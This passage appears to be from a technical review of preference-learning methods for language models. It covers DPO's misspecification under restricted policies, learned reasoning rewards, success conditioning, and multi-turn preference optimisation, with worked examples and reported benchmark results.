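The derivation assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example where this assumption fails. Three answers have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The model has a single adjustable number θ, and its probabilities are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. It can't make the first answer more likely without making the second, which has the highest reward, less likely.

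If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises θ to fit them. With β = 1, the results are:

| Training | First answer | Second (best) | Third | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, comparing first and third | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, comparing first and second | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| Maximising reward minus KL penalty | 9% | 67% | 24% | 2.42 |

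More data wouldn't help, because these figures are calculated for unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. The outcome depends on which pairs people happened to compare. By contrast, maximising the true reward minus the KL penalty can't lower the average reward, since the model could always keep the reference policy, where the penalty is zero.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable correction to each answer's implied reward. It allows only corrections that would leave the RLHF solution roughly unchanged. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data and tested it on exam questions from many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO.

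DPO can also fail because its loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. The loss can improve while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that the lost probability can go to answers with the opposite meaning, so training a model to refuse unsafe requests can make it refuse less often. This tends to happen when the preferred and rejected answers are similar, and removing the pairs that a similarity measure flagged prevented it.

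### Learning a reward from expert reasoning

Some recent work learns from demonstrations again, in the form of written solutions to problems. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a critic to tell expert answers from the model's own, for tasks where no program can check the answer. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts adversarial IRL to reasoning and uses the learned reward to train models, rank answers and locate errors.

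Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stay closest to MaxEnt IRL in *rePIRL*. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write four solutions to each of 7,000 mathematics problems and 7,000 programming problems. One network gives every token a reward, and another, the policy, writes solutions. Training alternates between the two networks and estimates Z by weighting solutions sampled from the policy, as in guided cost learning.

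Several changes keep the training stable. The reward network's loss uses the average reward per token instead of the total. The policy's own correct solutions count as expert solutions, and only its failures count as samples. In the main experiments, the policy also earns a reward for correct answers, and the learned reward has only 5% or 10% as much weight. With these changes, the learned reward no longer maximises the MaxEnt likelihood, and the method relies on knowing which answers are correct.

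The estimate of Z is probably rough as well. The policy writes only four attempts per problem, often long ones, and if the log weights of two attempts differ by 10, one counts about 22,000 times as much as the other. The weights also contain no reference model, so all token sequences are equally likely before the reward is applied, and the reward has to account for the expert's grammar as well as its correct reasoning.

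Wu and colleagues tested two small Qwen models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters. The figures are average accuracies in per cent:

| Training | Maths, 3B | Coding, 3B | Maths, 4B | Coding, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| Imitating the expert | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| Rewarding correct answers | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| rePIRL | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

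The learned reward helped in all four cases, but the smallest gain, the 3B model's in mathematics, depends heavily on two problems. About three quarters of it comes from one 30-problem contest, in which the model solved three problems when trained with the learned reward and one when trained by rewarding correct answers.

To test the reward itself, Wu and colleagues froze it and used it alone to train a fresh copy of the 4B model on a different set of mathematics problems. The new policy did about as well as one trained on correct answers, whereas the robot's reward for pouring almonds failed a similar test. But the new policy started from the same model as the original and the problems were similar, so it remains unclear how far such a reward transfers.

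### Conditioning on success

When a program can check answers, the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The KL-regularised optimum then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the relative probabilities of the correct answers unchanged. As β approaches zero, the optimum becomes the reference model conditioned on being correct. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) proposes this conditioned model as the ideal target because it is the closest to the reference model among all distributions that are always correct. For this target, the optimality variable is 1 when the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and Z is the reference model's probability of giving a correct answer.

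Training a model to match this target is difficult. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for any positive β the optimum gives wrong answers some probability, while the filtered model gives them none. The KL divergence from the optimum to the filtered model is therefore infinite however small β is, so a developer can't train a model by minimising it. Setting β to zero doesn't work either, because a model that always writes the same correct answer then scores as well as one that keeps the full variety of correct answers.

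The exact optimum keeps that variety, but real training often loses it. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* attributes the loss to the direction of the KL divergence, which lets a model concentrate on a few high-reward answers. It uses other divergences to trade accuracy against variety. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) applies the penalty only to the distribution over correct answers. On mathematics problems, this gave higher accuracy than an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength.

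A simpler method is to sample solutions, keep the correct ones and train the model to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyses the policy that this aims for. By Bayes' rule, it is

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) Q(s, a) / V(s),

where π₀ is the old policy, Q(s, a) is its chance of success after action a, and V(s) is its chance of success from state s. The weights are success probabilities, not exponentials, so there is no temperature to choose.

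Russo proves that π₊ makes the largest first-order improvement possible within a limit on how far the policy may move. The limit uses the χ² divergence, which heavily penalises making rare actions common. The data determine the size of the limit through the ratio of Q's standard deviation to its mean across the old policy's actions. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, this ratio is 0.01. The relative improvement is its square, 0.0001, so success rises from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the gain from always choosing the better action.

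This weakness disappears for text with a fixed checker, because each complete response is either right or wrong and exact conditioning produces the filtered model in a single step. Conditioning yields small improvements when success is partly random, for example when people disagree about an answer. If 49.5% of people approve of one answer and 50.5% approve of another, conditioning on approval barely changes the model, whereas maximising expected approval with β = 0.001 would make it choose the more approved answer almost every time.

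In practice, developers repeat the process. Russo shows that if the model draws new samples after every small update, each update follows the ordinary policy gradient divided by the success rate. This is the gradient of the log success rate, the objective that *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes to maximise. Dividing by the success rate gives harder problems more weight. A problem that the model solves half the time is weighted by 2, and one it solves 1% of the time by 100. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the same gradient as a sum over k of 1/k times the gradient of the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the k = 1 term.

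### Tool results and other people's replies

The fit can break when some of the text comes from outside the model. Search results and user replies also become part of the state, but the model doesn't choose them. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) notes that transitions are still deterministic if a tool adds no randomness. Running a program usually meets this condition, but talking with a person doesn't.

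Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, work out what this does to DPO. For a trajectory with outside replies, the reward under the best policy is

R(τ) = β Σₜ log(π*(aₜ | sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)) + V(s₁) + Σₜ [V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(sₜ₊₁)]].

The second term cancels when two trajectories start from the same prompt. The third term is how much better the replies were than expected. If the replies are deterministic, this term is zero, and DPO works as long as the program excludes the outside text from the model's probabilities. Using this method with a code interpreter, Xiong and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems from 46.1% to 51.2%.

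With random replies, the luck term remains and DPO is biased. Suppose a chatbot can answer plainly, for a reward of 0, or open with a joke, which leads to a reward of 2 or −4 with equal probability. The reference model does each half the time, and β is 1. These are the rewards from the earlier gamble, so the best policy jokes 27% of the time. People comparing a joking conversation with a plain one prefer the joking one 88% of the time when the joke works and 2% of the time when it doesn't, an average of 45%. DPO leaves out the luck term, so it trains the chatbot to joke 45% of the time. A comparison records which conversation was better but not by how much, so DPO penalizes a very bad outcome only slightly more than a moderately bad one.

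Xiong and colleagues suggest training a second network to estimate V and using it to correct for luck, but this gives up much of DPO's simplicity. In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) change the objective instead. They constrain how often the agent visits each state and action, which makes the partition function independent of the state. They also adjust for differences in length.

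*Follow the Winners* finds that GRPO, which scores each response against the average of several responses to the same prompt, is neutral towards risk, while DPO and the paper's own rank-based method have a bounded bias that can favour risk. In a test with one good option and one very noisy bad option, DPO and the rank-based method ended up choosing at random as the noise grew. GRPO kept choosing the good option, but only with a smaller learning rate. The bias may matter less in real tasks. On questions that required a search tool, the rank-based method answered 35.5% correctly, against published results of 33.6% for GRPO and 32.5% for PPO.

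Success conditioning avoids the optimism of exponentiated rewards, because Q(s, a) already averages over the possible replies. Russo proves that exact conditioning never lowers the success rate, even in a random environment. But the training data contains only successes, so it overstates how often the new policy will succeed. Suppose a chatbot uses two approaches equally often, and one succeeds with 80% of users and the other with 40%. A model trained on the successful conversations will use the better approach two thirds of the time and succeed with 67% of users, up from 60%.
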